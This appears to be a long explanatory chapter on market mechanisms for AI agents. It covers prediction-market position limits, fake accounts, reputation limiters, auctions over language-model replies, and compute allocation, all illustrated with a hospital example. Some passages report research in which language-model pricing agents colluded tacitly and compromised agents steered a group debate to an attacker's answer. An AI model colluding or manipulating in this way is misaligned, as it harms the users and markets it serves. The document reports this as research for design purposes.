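Betting exchanges have used position limits, which cap how much one trader can bet in a market. The Iowa Electronic Markets had strict limits, and PredictIt's was $3,500 per market in 2025. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) notes that much of the evidence for accurate prediction markets comes from exchanges like these. Newer exchanges allow far larger bets, and Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million. We can therefore infer little from the older evidence about the accuracy of markets where some traders bet very large sums.

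In their simulations, as among Kelly bettors, a mistaken whale's effect on the price grew with the whale's share of the money. The effect lasted longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to learn. The researchers recommend considering limits on trades or budgets "where enforceable". Such limits are hard to enforce, since someone with $1 million needs only 286 accounts to get around PredictIt's.

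Limits also weaken the traders who correct errors, so a limit that only honest traders obey makes capture easier. With b at 100 and a limit of 5 units, an engineer who knows that B's chance is 0.70 can raise its price only from 0.50 to 0.52, and raising it to 0.70 takes 11 people. If the supplier uses seven accounts to push B from 0.62 to 0.72, reversing the move takes three honest traders at their limits, whereas one could do it if there were no limit.

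Quadratic voting applies the square-root idea to preferences. Each person may buy several votes on a question, and the total cost is the square of the number of votes, so the first vote costs 1 unit, the second 3 and the third 5. People who care more can buy more votes, but the rising cost discourages anyone from buying enough to dominate the result. A nurse who spends 100 units from one account gets 10 votes, but a supplier can avoid the rising cost by spreading 100 units over 100 accounts, which gets 100 votes.

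Quadratic funding, which some charitable and open-source funds use to match donations, is even more vulnerable to multiple accounts. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If a donor gives 100 units from one account, the project receives 100. If the donor splits the same 100 units equally across 100 accounts, the project receives 10,000, and the fund pays the extra 9,900. A donor who owns the project also gets their own 100 units back.

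*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) combines quadratic voting with forecasting. Participants first predict how each option would affect outsiders, such as the hospital's patients, using either a wagering mechanism or a prediction market. They then buy votes, and the network chooses by a lottery weighted towards the most popular option. Because every option has some chance of being chosen, the network can use the scaled payments described earlier to keep the forecasts almost honest.

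With two options, the expected result approaches the best possible one as the total benefit at stake grows relative to the largest individual interest. The guaranteed limit on the shortfall shrinks slowly, and this ratio must become 32 times as large to cut that limit to a quarter. A supplier with thousands of units at stake keeps the ratio low. The proof also takes the list of participants as given. A supplier with 100 accounts would look like 100 people with modest interests, so the guarantee would seem to apply when it did not.

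### When an agent can be copied

Each false account used to take a person some effort to create and run convincingly, but an AI agent can now do both for its owner. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a system that lets AI agents on public blockchains register an identity and receive ratings from clients. Owners are not allowed to rate their own agents, but they can get around this rule by using another address. The researchers found that the median cost of faking a reputation was $0.055 on the Ethereum blockchain and less than half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. They flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the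 blockchain, as coordinated false accounts. Without the flagged ratings, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum and 87% on Base would have had no valid ratings left. Most of the 170,000 registered agents were also unusable, since only 3% to 15% had a valid registration file and listed a way to reach them.

Charging for accounts would not solve the problem. In the earlier example, B's supplier needed seven accounts to win a contract worth 5,000 units. To deter it, the network would have to charge more than 700 units per account for the right to bet 5 units, which no honest trader would pay.

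Copying also makes "one account per agent" a meaningless rule. A hospital might have good reasons to run 50 agents, one for each ward, and a single agent might manage bets for 50 people. The limit has to apply to whoever gives the agents their money and instructions. Software can give each account its own writing style and betting history, so searching for accounts that behave alike will probably catch mostly careless operators. Honest accounts may also behave alike if they run on the same model.

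### Influence that participants have to earn

The network could ignore money and base influence on past accuracy, which takes time to acquire. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, designed such a method for websites that recommend books or films, where sellers pay for false ratings. Applied to forecasts, their influence limiter works as follows:

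1. The designer chooses n, the number of false accounts to withstand, and c, the total damage they may do. Each new account starts with a reputation of c/n.
2. When an account submits a forecast, the system reduces its effect so that the harm it can do is no greater than the account's reputation.
3. Once the outcome is known, the system checks whether the account's contribution made the prediction better or worse.
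4. It adds any improvement to the account's reputation and subtracts any harm.

Suppose the network measures harm by squared error and sets c at 1 and n at 100, so that each account starts with a reputation of 0.01. In a simple version, an account's reputation is the fraction of its proposed move that counts. If a new account tries to raise the estimated chance that B meets its target from 0.50 to 0.80, the system raises it to 0.503. The full move would reduce the squared error by 0.21 if B met its target and increase it by 0.39 if B missed. The account's reputation changes by 1% of those amounts, to 0.0121 or 0.0061.

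An account can never lose more reputation than it has, so its net damage over all decisions is at most c/n. The total damage from n accounts is therefore at most c, however the attacker times and coordinates the forecasts. Resnick and Sami also show that participants who want as much influence as possible should report honestly. Reputation behaves much like a Kelly bettor's wealth, except that nobody can start with a larger balance.

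The bound covers the total over all decisions, though, and the hospital's supplier cares about only one. With the settings above, 31 new accounts that all claimed B was certain to succeed would raise B's forecast from 0.62 to 0.72, enough to beat A. To prevent 100 such accounts from doing this, the network would have to reduce c to about 0.30, or lower if the contest were closer. A patient supplier could also forecast honestly for years, then use the reputation it had built in the quarter when its own product was being considered. It would still have captured that decision, even though its net effect on accuracy might be positive.

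Resnick and Sami also count only the immediate effect of a forecast, so their method does not penalize someone for misleading later forecasters into making mistakes.

Protection against false accounts also delays the influence of honest newcomers. Suppose an engineer regularly knows that the chance of an outcome is 0.80 when the current forecast is 0.50. Their reputation typically grows by about 5.5% per decision, so it takes about 86 decisions to rise from 0.01 to 1, when their forecasts count in full. That is more than 21 years in a network that makes four decisions a year. Protection against a million false accounts instead of 100 would raise the wait to about 258 decisions.

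Resnick and Sami proved that the information the limiter discards from each honest participant grows at most with the logarithm of n/c. In a companion paper, they showed that no other method can do fundamentally better. Their proof uses attackers who guess at random. For a while, a knowledgeable participant's results look like those of a lucky guesser, so a system that restrains the guessers has to restrain the expert too. As the number of possible false accounts grows without limit, the system must eventually ignore everyone, so the limiter cannot replace a limit on accounts.

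*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a method in which each user's worst-case loss does not depend on the number of users. It protects every group of honest users at once, even if their tastes conflict. However, it is built for people deciding whether to deal with each other, while the hospital's decision market must produce one forecast for everyone.

Track records suit AI agents better than the hospital's staff. An agent that answers 100 forecasting questions a day could build a full reputation within a day of the results coming in. But the questions would have to resemble the decision at hand, and an agent's record of predicting waiting times may be a poor guide to how well it can forecast the effects of triage software. The limiter also can't use forecasts about rejected models to update an agent's reputation.

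### Deposits, payment records and identity checks

Because ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens, a rich participant could also buy an agent with an excellent record instead of building up its own. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a related problem, in which an agent builds a reputation, cheats once and starts again under a new name. A better and longer record brings in more business, so the agent has more to lose by cheating but also more to steal. Reputation keeps the agent honest only if rebuilding it is slow or expensive enough.

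Gatta and colleagues consider adding a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. This discourages cheating, but it also raises costs for honest agents and can change how much effort they put in. A deposit works best when cheating is easy to prove, as when an agent takes payment and delivers nothing. In a decision market, a false bid looks the same as an honest mistake, and taking deposits from everyone who was wrong would just make the bet larger. Deposits also favour participants with spare capital, which is the advantage the network was meant to limit.

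Payment records are harder to fake than ratings. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent looking for a new supplier start with suppliers it has already paid, find their other customers, and see whom else those customers have paid. In the strictest version, a new supplier's score is the most money that could flow along these links if each link could carry only as much as was actually paid. An attacker can move money between its own accounts for just the fees, but to connect those accounts to the buyer's network, it has to spend real money with a supplier it does not control.

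The researchers tested several versions on 66 million payments by AI agents. The most accurate version ranked the buyer's actual next supplier first for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by popularity. Manipulating that version cost 20% of what the buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for the usual method of recommending what similar customers bought. If the hospital network had spent 1,000 units with known suppliers, manipulating its ranking at the 20% rate would cost about 200 units, which might stop a petty fraudster but not a company seeking a 5,000-unit contract.

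*AgentValve* (2026) applies a similar idea to payments, using a network of trust between agents to limit how much a client can lose to false identities. Attackers can still pose as buyers, pay honest agents and leave bad reviews, which uses up capacity that honest payments need.

All these methods make influence expensive, so they are less effective at restraining a participant with many accounts if that participant is also rich. Limiting a rich participant requires knowing which accounts belong to them. Ramji and colleagues note that proof-of-personhood credentials, which certify that an account belongs to a distinct human, do not measure the quality of a service, but enforcing a position limit only requires counting each participant once.

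A useful credential for an agent names the person or company behind it. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that people should generally be free to use agents wherever they are entitled to act themselves, and that agents should disclose their purpose and who authorised them. A market could then let a supplier run as many agents as it liked but apply a single 5-unit limit to all of them combined.

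The supplier could still pay strangers to bet on its behalf, who would have genuine credentials. It might also take over other people's agents, which would still pass an identity check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites an experiment in which a few compromised agents steered a group debate towards the attacker's answer by arguing confidently.

The hospital network could avoid some of these problems by admitting only its own staff, whose identities it already knows from the payroll. Each employee would get one account, and a manipulator who wanted their help would have to bribe people who could lose their jobs. But the network would shut out an independent engineer who had tested B. And with a limit of 5 units, a few dozen busy nurses might not trade enough to correct a mistake.

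## Auctions over what a language model says

In an auction over a language model's output, people pay to influence what the model says, whereas a prediction market rewards them for being right. Suppose the hospital network runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions and funds it by selling influence over the answers. When a patient asks what to do about back pain, a surgical clinic and a physiotherapy practice both want the reply to recommend them.

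### Bidding for the next word

The token auction of Dütting and colleagues blends the bidders' language models one word at a time, according to their bids. Suppose the reply so far reads "For lasting relief, consider", the clinic bids 2 and the practice bids 1:

| Probability of the next word | Surgery | Physiotherapy | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's model (bid 2) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Practice's model (bid 1) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
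| Linear combination | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Log-linear combination | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The linear rule averages the probabilities with the bids as weights, much as a market among Kelly bettors averages beliefs weighted by wealth:

q(t) = (b₁ × p₁(t) + b₂ × p₂(t)) / (b₁ + b₂)

The log-linear rule averages the logarithms, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

ln q(t) = (b₁ × ln p₁(t) + b₂ × ln p₂(t)) / (b₁ + b₂) − constant

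Each rule imitates a stage of training. The linear rule gives the same result as training a model on both bidders' texts, mixed in proportion to their bids. The log-linear rule gives the same result as training a shared model with the weighted average of the bidders' reward functions, which rate a model's output during training.

No advertiser could say what every possible set of probabilities is worth to it, so Dütting and colleagues assume very little about what bidders want. A bidder prefers one set of probabilities to another if every token's probability in the first is at least as close to the one in the bidder's own model, and on the same side of it. They then impose two conditions on the auction. A bidder must pay more if and only if it gets probabilities it likes better, and whether a higher bid helps a bidder must not depend on what the others bid. They prove that any auction meeting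 both conditions is equivalent to one with a monotone rule, under which raising a bid never gives the bidder a result it likes less.

The linear rule is monotone, but the log-linear rule is not. In the example, both bidders want "rest" to have a probability of 0.20, which it has when the clinic bids nothing. Under the log-linear rule, a bid of 1 from the clinic raises that probability to 0.27, further from what either bidder wants.

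A monotone rule allows a version of the second-price auction, in which the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. The system draws a random number and works out which word it would produce at each possible bid from the clinic. With the linear rule, the clinic's bid of 2 changes "physiotherapy" to "surgery" in 40 draws out of 100. If a bid of 0.5 would have been enough in one of those draws, the clinic pays 0.5. It pays nothing in the other 60 draws, because its bid made no difference. On average the clinic pays 0.26 units for this word and the practice pays 0.09.

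Dütting and colleagues tried both rules on a version of Google's Bard model. Under the linear rule, an airline and a resort appeared in the same advertisement when the airline had between 40% and 75% of the total bids. The log-linear rule produced joint advertisements only at 45% and 50%. When Gamma Hotel and Beta Resort competed, each advertisement promoted only one of them. With nearly equal bids, the linear rule produced the names "Gamma Resort" and "Beta Hotel", which do not exist. The researchers expect further training to fix this, but a similar mix-up in a medical reply could attach one clinic's name to another's treatment.

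The design also assumes that bidders submit their real models. If the clinic submitted a model that always chose "surgery", the linear rule would give the word a probability of 0.70, which is what the clinic wanted. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) make this objection and two others in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*. A bidder's bill grows with the length of the text. A bidder may also pay for most of a sentence and then lose the word that matters, such as its own name, or see a "not" reverse the meaning.

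### Bidding for whole answers

Soumalias and colleagues propose an auction called MOSAIC that avoids these problems by selling influence over complete replies:

1. A language model writes several candidate replies.
2. Each bidder reports how much each candidate is worth to it, which may be a negative amount.
3. The system picks one candidate at random, favouring those with high total value and those that a reference model, trained to be useful to the user, would be likely to write.

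With enough candidates, the probability of a reply y approaches

P(y) ∝ P_ref(y) × e^(total reported value of y / τ)

where P_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of writing y, and ∝ means that the system rescales the results to add up to 1. If a different model writes the candidates, the system corrects for how often that model would produce each one. This formula maximises the bidders' expected total value minus a penalty, τ times the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the reference model's. Companies use the same kind of objective to train chatbots on human ratings, with the ratings in place of the bids.

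Each bidder pays the value it reports for the replies, averaged over the final probabilities, minus

τ × ln(average of e^(reported value / τ))

where the second average uses the probabilities that would apply without that bidder. The difference works out to τ times the KL divergence between the probabilities with the bidder and those without it, so τ has much the same role here as b has in the LMSR.

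The clinic pays this price for whatever shift its report causes. After paying, it is best off if each reply's probability is multiplied by e^(true value / τ) and then rescaled, and an honest report produces exactly that shift. Honesty is therefore the clinic's best strategy whatever the others report, even with only a few candidate replies. VCG, the classic truthful auction, charges bidders for the loss they impose on others. It would guarantee honesty here only if the system could find the exact optimum, which is impractical with a language model.

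Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC on 50 questions, each with two invented advertisers and 25 random seeds, using the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. It needed about 20 candidates to come close to the ideal probabilities, which took about as much computing as five ordinary queries. This worked only if the model writing the candidates was told who the advertisers were. Four candidates written with that information did better than 20 from the plain reference model, which rarely mentioned any brand.

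In one example, a user asks how to learn an instrument online. Without the advertisers' descriptions, the reply begins by recommending regular practice and a good teacher, but when they are included, it begins with a company that sells online lessons and another that sells instruments.

### What the penalty stops a rich bidder from buying

Suppose the reference model would recommend the surgical clinic in 1% of its replies, and nobody else bids. The table shows how often the clinic appears, depending on τ and how much the clinic values a recommendation.

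| Value of a recommendation | τ = 5 | τ = 10 | τ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 6.9% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| 50 units | 99.6% | 60.0% | 6.9% |
| 250 units | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Most the clinic could have to pay | 23 units | 46 units | 115 units |

With τ at 10 and a value of 50, the clinic pays 20.9 units to appear in 60% of replies. A high τ limits the influence of a bidder with less money, but making a reply certain costs at most τ × ln(1/P_ref). When τ is 10, even a reply that the reference model would write once in a million times costs at most 138 units. A rich enough clinic can therefore buy any reply that has a nonzero chance under the reference model, as long as that reply is among the candidates. The network would have to filter out dangerous replies before the auction, which it can do because it controls the model that writes them.

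The penalty is also a poor measure of harm. It depends on how unusual a reply is, so a strange but harmless phrase gets the same penalty as equally rare bad advice.

Multiple accounts are a more serious problem. If the clinic enters twice and each account claims that a recommendation is worth 150 units, either account alone would be enough to secure the recommendation, so neither changes the probabilities or pays much. With τ at 10, the clinic appears in almost every reply for a total of less than 0.001 units. Someone who controls two accounts can therefore gain by lying, even though honesty is the best strategy for each account separately. The token auction has a milder version of this problem. If the clinic split its bid of 2 into two bids of 1, the text would stay the same and its average bill for the word would fall from 0.26 units to 0.09.

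Soumalias and colleagues point out that a company that stays out of the auction is still affected by a reply that its rivals have shaped. A bidder that dislikes the likely replies may have to pay just to make them less common.

### When bidders also know something useful

The surgical clinic may know things that would improve the reply, such as how its past patients recovered. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) studies bidders who have both preferences and information. It proves that no payment rule based only on bidders' reports can always produce the best outcome and leave no bidder regretting honesty after learning what the others reported. Honesty about preferences and honesty about facts each require payments of a particular form, and in some cases no single formula can meet both requirements.

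Their solution is to set payments only after seeing how users respond. Suppose the reply must include how many weeks of exercise to try before considering surgery. Each bidder loses the square of the gap between the number given and the number it wants. The physiotherapy practice wants the medically best number, while the clinic wants a number four weeks lower. The mechanism uses the best estimate minus two weeks, and the clinic pays 4 units for this bias. If the clinic's records move the best estimate from six weeks to nine, the mechanism pays it 9 units on average for the information. The clinic then receives a net 5 units, and the number in the reply is seven weeks.

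The practice also pays 4 units, even though it only moved the number towards the truth. The mechanism charges bidders for the losses they impose on other bidders, and the patient is not a bidder. Bergemann and colleagues' version for language models adds a charge for moving the output away from a reference model, which would help the practice if the reference model gave sound advice.

The bidders are fully honest if the network eventually learns the truth, or if it gets an unbiased estimate and their gains and losses are proportional to the quantity being estimated. In many other cases they are nearly honest, and they approach full honesty as the data improve. Bergemann and colleagues suggest using clicks, follow-up questions and reading time as data. With those measures, the clinics would have reason to be honest about which replies hold patients' attention, and those replies may be frightening.

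Even when clicks are observed, an advertiser can sometimes win by exaggerating its click rate. Suppose one advertiser earns 10 units per click and would get clicks from 1% of users, while another earns 6 per click and would get them from 3%. The second should win, because its advertisement is worth 0.18 units per view and the first's only 0.10. But if the winner pays 6 units per click, the first advertiser can claim a very high click rate, win, and make 4 units on each of its few clicks. Nobody sees how many clicks the losing advertisement would have received, just as nobody sees how the rejected triage model would have performed. Bergemann and colleagues mention the remedy used in decision markets, which is to choose at random occasionally and scale the payments, but it has the same drawback here.

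### When AI agents do the bidding

Two clinics that want the same reply could exaggerate together, just as one clinic with two accounts could, and they may not need an agreement to do so. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for two competing firms. They told each agent to pursue long-term profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices, yet they soon charged more than competing firms normally would.

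Small changes in the instructions affected prices. Agents reminded to focus on long-term profit set higher prices than agents told that a lower price could bring more sales. To find out why, the researchers replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another run, and its prices rose substantially. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the main pricing results also hold for GPT-5.2.

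Fish and colleagues found similar behavior in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid and colluding bidders gain by bidding low. If bidders did this in the hospital's auction, the hospital would sell influence over its chatbot for too little. Under MOSAIC, allies would instead gain by bidding too high. These experiments make tacit cooperation among bidding agents plausible, but they are not direct evidence that agents would learn to overbid together.

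Agents can also fail to bid their true values when doing so would serve them best. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran second-price auctions for items worth up to $49 to each bidder. Four older models bid too little, by an average of $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B. When the price rose step by step and the agents only had to decide whether to stay in, Gemma's average error fell to $0.30. More capable models bid close to their true values even in the second-price auctions.

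Explaining why honest bidding is safe also improved the agents' bids, but there was no matching gain in understanding in the plans they wrote beforehand, so the network could not judge an agent's bidding by reading its reasons. MOSAIC's payments are harder to explain than those of a second-price auction, so a clinic with a weak agent might buy less influence than it wanted.

### What honest bids leave out

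As in an auction for places in a queue, even honest bids depend on how much money people have. Suppose patients could bid in MOSAIC too. With τ at 10, the surgical clinic values a recommendation at 50 units and appears in 60% of replies. A patient with little money, whom needless surgery would harm badly, might pay at most 10 units to avoid the recommendation. Bidding that amount honestly would lower the clinic's share to 36%. A rich patient facing the same harm might pay up to 100 units, and an honest bid would lower the share to less than 0.01%.

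A payment rule that rewards honesty stops the clinic from overstating what a recommendation is worth to it. The rule does not address the difference between the two patients, and real patients would not bid at all.

Monroe and Waggoner's mechanism, which combines quadratic voting with forecasts, gives people weight in a decision without requiring them to pay. Suppose the network must choose between letting clinics bid on the chatbot's replies and banning the practice. The surgical clinic would gain 100 units from bidding. Forecasters predict that a ban would make patients 300 units better off in total. The mechanism creates imaginary voters, divides the 300 units among them, and votes on their behalf. Each option's chance of being chosen is proportional to e raised to its vote total.

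If the clinic were the only voter and n votes for an option cost 50n² units, there would be a 62% chance that bidding goes ahead. Adding the imaginary voters lowers that to 30%. The clinic's money still affects the result, but the patients' interests are now counted at their full predicted size.

The forecasts are harder to distort than one might expect. Monroe and Waggoner prove that manipulation can move a predicted effect by at most a fixed multiple of the largest stake that any participant has in the decision, and the network can shrink this multiple by making forecasting errors more expensive. Large stakes weaken the overall guarantee, however. With two options and negligible forecasting errors, the mechanism secures at least the following share of the best possible total benefit:

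1 − (4/T)^(2/5)

T is that best total divided by the largest stake. If the largest stake is 0.1% of the total, the guarantee is 89%, and at 1% it is 72%. At 25% the guarantee is zero, although the actual result may still be good. In the example above, the clinic's stake is a third of the total, and the mechanism achieves 80% of the best result on average.

The mechanism keeps outsiders from being ignored because they have no money to bid, but the participants still vote according to what they can pay. The welfare guarantee also assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to everyone. Someone has to decide how many units a month of back pain is worth, and if the network bases that value on what patients would pay to avoid the pain, poor patients again count for less. The network must also be able to measure the effect on patients afterwards, or it cannot pay the forecasters.

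Running forecasts and a vote for every reply would be far too slow. The network could instead use the mechanism occasionally, to set τ or decide which kinds of company may bid.

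## Bidding for computing power

An AI agent needs processor time to work out what to bid before it can trade on triage model B or bid for a chatbot's reply. When agents request more processor time than is available, whoever allocates it also decides which agents can act first and which can think longest.

In a decision market, agents profit by acting on new information first. Suppose a new test report puts B's chance of meeting its target at 0.70 while B's price is still 0.50. With b at 100, the first agent to read the report and correct the price expects to earn 8.2 units. An agent that reaches the same conclusion a minute later earns nothing. Speed matters even more when the buyers are AI agents that barely compare offers. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), businesses that replied first to a shopping agent had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. GPT-4.1, one of the models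 that compared offers most, still took the first offer 60% of the time in one scenario and the third offer only 13% of the time.

Longer thinking also helps, though sometimes only a little. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy on olympiad-level mathematics problems rose from 69.2% with a single attempt to 71.8% after two rounds of revision. An agent with neither speed nor time may still be right about B, but the market may close before it can trade.

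### A place in the queue

In September 2026, Harris and colleagues proposed a queue auction in which users bid to move their requests from the back of a batch to the front. A request halfway along counts as receiving half the value of the full move.

The auction groups requests that begin with the same text, because serving the highest bids first would slow everyone down. When a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results that it can reuse for other requests with the same beginning. The hospital's agents might send one long clinical guideline many times, each time with a different question. If the system mixes these requests with unrelated ones, it runs out of memory for the stored results and has to compute them again. The auction serves the group with the highest average bid first, and bids also determine the order within each group.

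Suppose three ward agents share a guideline and bid 9, 2 and 1 units, while a fourth agent bids 5 for an unrelated request. The ward agents' average bid is 4, so the fourth agent goes first, even ahead of the one that bid 9. It pays for the delay it causes the ward agents. Without its bid, each of them would move up one place, a third of the way from back to front. Together, those moves are worth a third of 9 + 2 + 1, or 4 units. The fourth agent pays those 4 units whether it bids 5 or 50, so it has no reason to misstate how much going first is worth to it.

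This protection covers bids, but not requests sent to manipulate the order. If the fourth agent's request were worth only 3 units, the ward agents would go first. But the fourth agent could send two extra requests that start with the ward agents' guideline and bid nothing, which would lower the ward group's average to 2.4. Its real request would then go first for 2.4 units. Only the provider's ordinary charge for the extra requests would discourage this.

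Harris and colleagues tested the auction on one processor with a queue of 1,024 requests, using randomly generated values and honest bids. The auction raised the total value to users by 12% to 18.6% over the same grouping without bids, and the average wait hardly changed. When only one group bid anything, the gain reached about 100%. The auction produced about 80% of the value that sorting purely by bid did, but sorting that way made the average wait up to 12 times as long.

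Larger batches put more requests in each auction, but they take longer to fill. When one request arrived per second, the average wait for the start of a reply was 45 seconds with batches of 64 and 328 seconds with batches of 512.

Pricing becomes harder when an agent needs several services that share hardware. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (Lovén, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) shows that exact prices and honest bidding are compatible when any two services' sets of hardware are either separate or nested. In the paper's simulations, a single partial overlap made the allocation suboptimal in 14.7% of busy rounds, and honest bidding was no longer safe in those cases.

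### Spending a fixed budget

A user who bids honestly in every batch may run out of money by noon. Harris and colleagues therefore designed an automatic bidder that scales down all of a user's bids by a common factor:

bid = value / (1 + μ)

The number μ starts at zero. After each batch, it rises if the user paid more than the target and falls, though never below zero, if the user paid less. Suppose a clinic has 600 units to spend over 60 batches, a target of 10 per batch, and the bidder adds 0.05 to μ for each unit of overspending. If the clinic pays 14 in the first batch, μ rises to 0.2, so the clinic next bids 5 units for a request worth 6. If demand follows a stable pattern, the bidder's average shortfall per batch, compared with the best bids in hindsight, roughly halves when the number of batches quadruples.

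When many users bid this way, requests can end up in the wrong order. A clinic that values its request at 10 but bids a fifth of that will lose to a firm that values its request at 3 and bids the full amount. Harris and colleagues prove that a batch keeps at least a certain share of its best possible value. That share is the smallest scaling factor divided by the largest, which is one fifth here. In their simulations, automatic bidding reduced total value by about 10% on average.

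These figures measure value by what users would pay, so a gain of 18.6% means that requests from users willing to pay more moved forward, whether or not those requests were urgent. If the richest users became twice as rich and doubled their bids, the measured total would rise even though nobody needed an answer more than before.

### Dividing capacity in proportion to bids

Instead of selling places in a queue, a provider can split its capacity:

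share = own bid / sum of all bids

This is the Kelly mechanism, after Frank Kelly, who has no connection with the Kelly bettors of earlier sections. Suppose three agents want 100 hours of processor time to study the triage models:

| Agent | Value of an hour | Bid | Hours received |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's supplier | 1.00 | 24 | 60 |
| Engineer | 0.50 | 8 | 20 |
| Nurse | 0.50 | 8 | 20 |

The price is 0.40 units per hour. The supplier values an hour at 1.00 and could afford more, but a higher bid would also raise the price of the hours it already gets. Doubling its bid to 48 would bring only 15 more hours for 24 more units. In general, an agent that anticipates its effect on the price stops bidding when

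value of another hour × (1 − own share) = price

This is 1.00 × 0.40 for the supplier and 0.50 × 0.80 for the others. Large bidders therefore hold back the most, which gives smaller ones some protection.

The same restraint reduces total value: the three agents get 80 units of value from the hours, while giving them all to the supplier would produce 100. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis, 2026) cites a proof by Johari and Tsitsiklis that total value never falls below 75% of the best possible. That guarantee assumes that bidders know each other's values. *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang, 2015) shows that the result can be arbitrarily bad when they don't.

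Caragiannis and colleagues propose dividing capacity in proportion to a power of each bid and charging everyone the same price per hour. With the fourth power, the efficiency guarantee rises from 75% to 89%, and the supplier's allocation in the example rises from 60 hours to 81. The rule is more efficient because it gives more capacity to whoever would pay most. If the supplier outbids the engineer only because it is richer, the rule therefore makes capture easier.

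The 75% guarantee fails completely when participants have limited budgets. Suppose a clinic would get 1,000 units of benefit from the whole capacity but has only 1 unit to spend, while a trading firm would get 100 units of benefit and has plenty of money. The firm does best to bid 9, which gives it 90% of the capacity. The total benefit is then 190, compared with 1,000 if the clinic had all the capacity.

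*The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* (Caragiannis and Voudouris, 2017) therefore uses a different measure, liquid welfare, which caps each user's benefit at that user's budget. The paper proves that proportional sharing achieves at least half of the maximum liquid welfare, and that with many users no other rule of this general kind can guarantee much more. The result for the clinic and the firm scores 90% of the maximum on this measure. The clinic's need counts for only 1 unit, so a high score can hide the problem that worries the hospital.

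Proportional sharing does better when users have similar budgets and different needs. *A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters*, by Feldman, Lai and Zhang, studies users who divide a fixed budget among several machines. A user can win most of an unpopular machine with a small bid and spend the rest of the budget elsewhere. In simulations with 100 machines, users reached about 90% of the maximum total value and rarely preferred anyone else's allocation. The worst-case proofs assume equal budgets, because one very rich user could make the result very inefficient or unfair.

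### Equal budgets in a private currency

The hospital network could create equal budgets by issuing a currency that buys only computing time. Tomašev and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed dividing resources through an auction in which everyone starts with the same purchasing power. In their version, agents bid for processor time, priority slots, datasets and tools for their users. The result should pass Dworkin's envy test, which requires that no user prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

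Economists call a closely related arrangement competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, which Hal Varian analysed in the 1970s. Everyone gets the same budget, and the organiser looks for prices at which the bundles users most want and can afford add up to exactly what is available. No user envies another, because they could have bought the other's bundle. With unequal budgets, only a weaker property holds. *A Market-Based Framework for Multi-Resource Allocation in Fog Computing* (2018) proves that a service with a tenth of another's budget would not prefer a tenth of the other's bundle to its own.

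Organisations already use currencies of this kind. Eric Budish adapted the equal-incomes approach to goods that cannot be divided, such as places in a course, and helped build Course Match, a system that allocates course places. Feeding America, a US network of food banks, auctions truckloads of donated food for a currency called "shares" (Cai, Li and Wu, 2026, *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling*).

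To compare the two kinds of budget, suppose a provider has 100 morning slots and 100 night slots. A clinic can use only the morning ones, because its patients arrive then. A trading firm can use either. The clinic has 10 units to spend on computing and the firm has 90. In both cases below, the price that balances supply and demand is 0.50 per slot:

| | Clinic | Trading firm |
|---|---|---|
| Money (10 and 90 units) | 20 morning | 80 morning, 100 night |
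| Equal budgets (50 credits each) | 100 morning | 100 night |

Under equal budgets, the firm gives up mornings it didn't particularly need, and neither side would prefer the other's slots. The firm also gets 80 fewer slots overall, which would be a real loss if its work were more useful than the clinic's.

If the provider had only morning slots, equal budgets would split them 50–50, however urgent the clinic's work was. Cai and colleagues explain that credits show which things a user wants more, but not whether one user's need is greater than another's. Making users waste time, as a queue does, shows how strong their needs are but destroys some of the benefit. They prove that the better of their two methods, one using credits and the other using waste such as waiting, always achieves at least 26% of the best possible benefit after the waste is subtracted, though either method alone can do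 far worse.

Bids reflect urgency better when users can spread their credits over time. In *Online Resource Sharing* (2025), users receive their whole budget at the start, and each round's highest bidder pays from what they have left. Suppose the clinic and the firm each have 50 credits for 100 mornings, with one slot per morning. If the firm spreads its credits evenly, it bids half a credit a day. The clinic can then bid up to 5 credits on each of its ten most urgent mornings and win them all.

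Budgets can also be unequal. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023) describes a market that issues credits in proportion to each participant's "fair share", so the network could give an emergency department more credits than an office. Somebody would have to decide those shares, and the supplier might try to influence that decision instead.

### Ways around equal budgets

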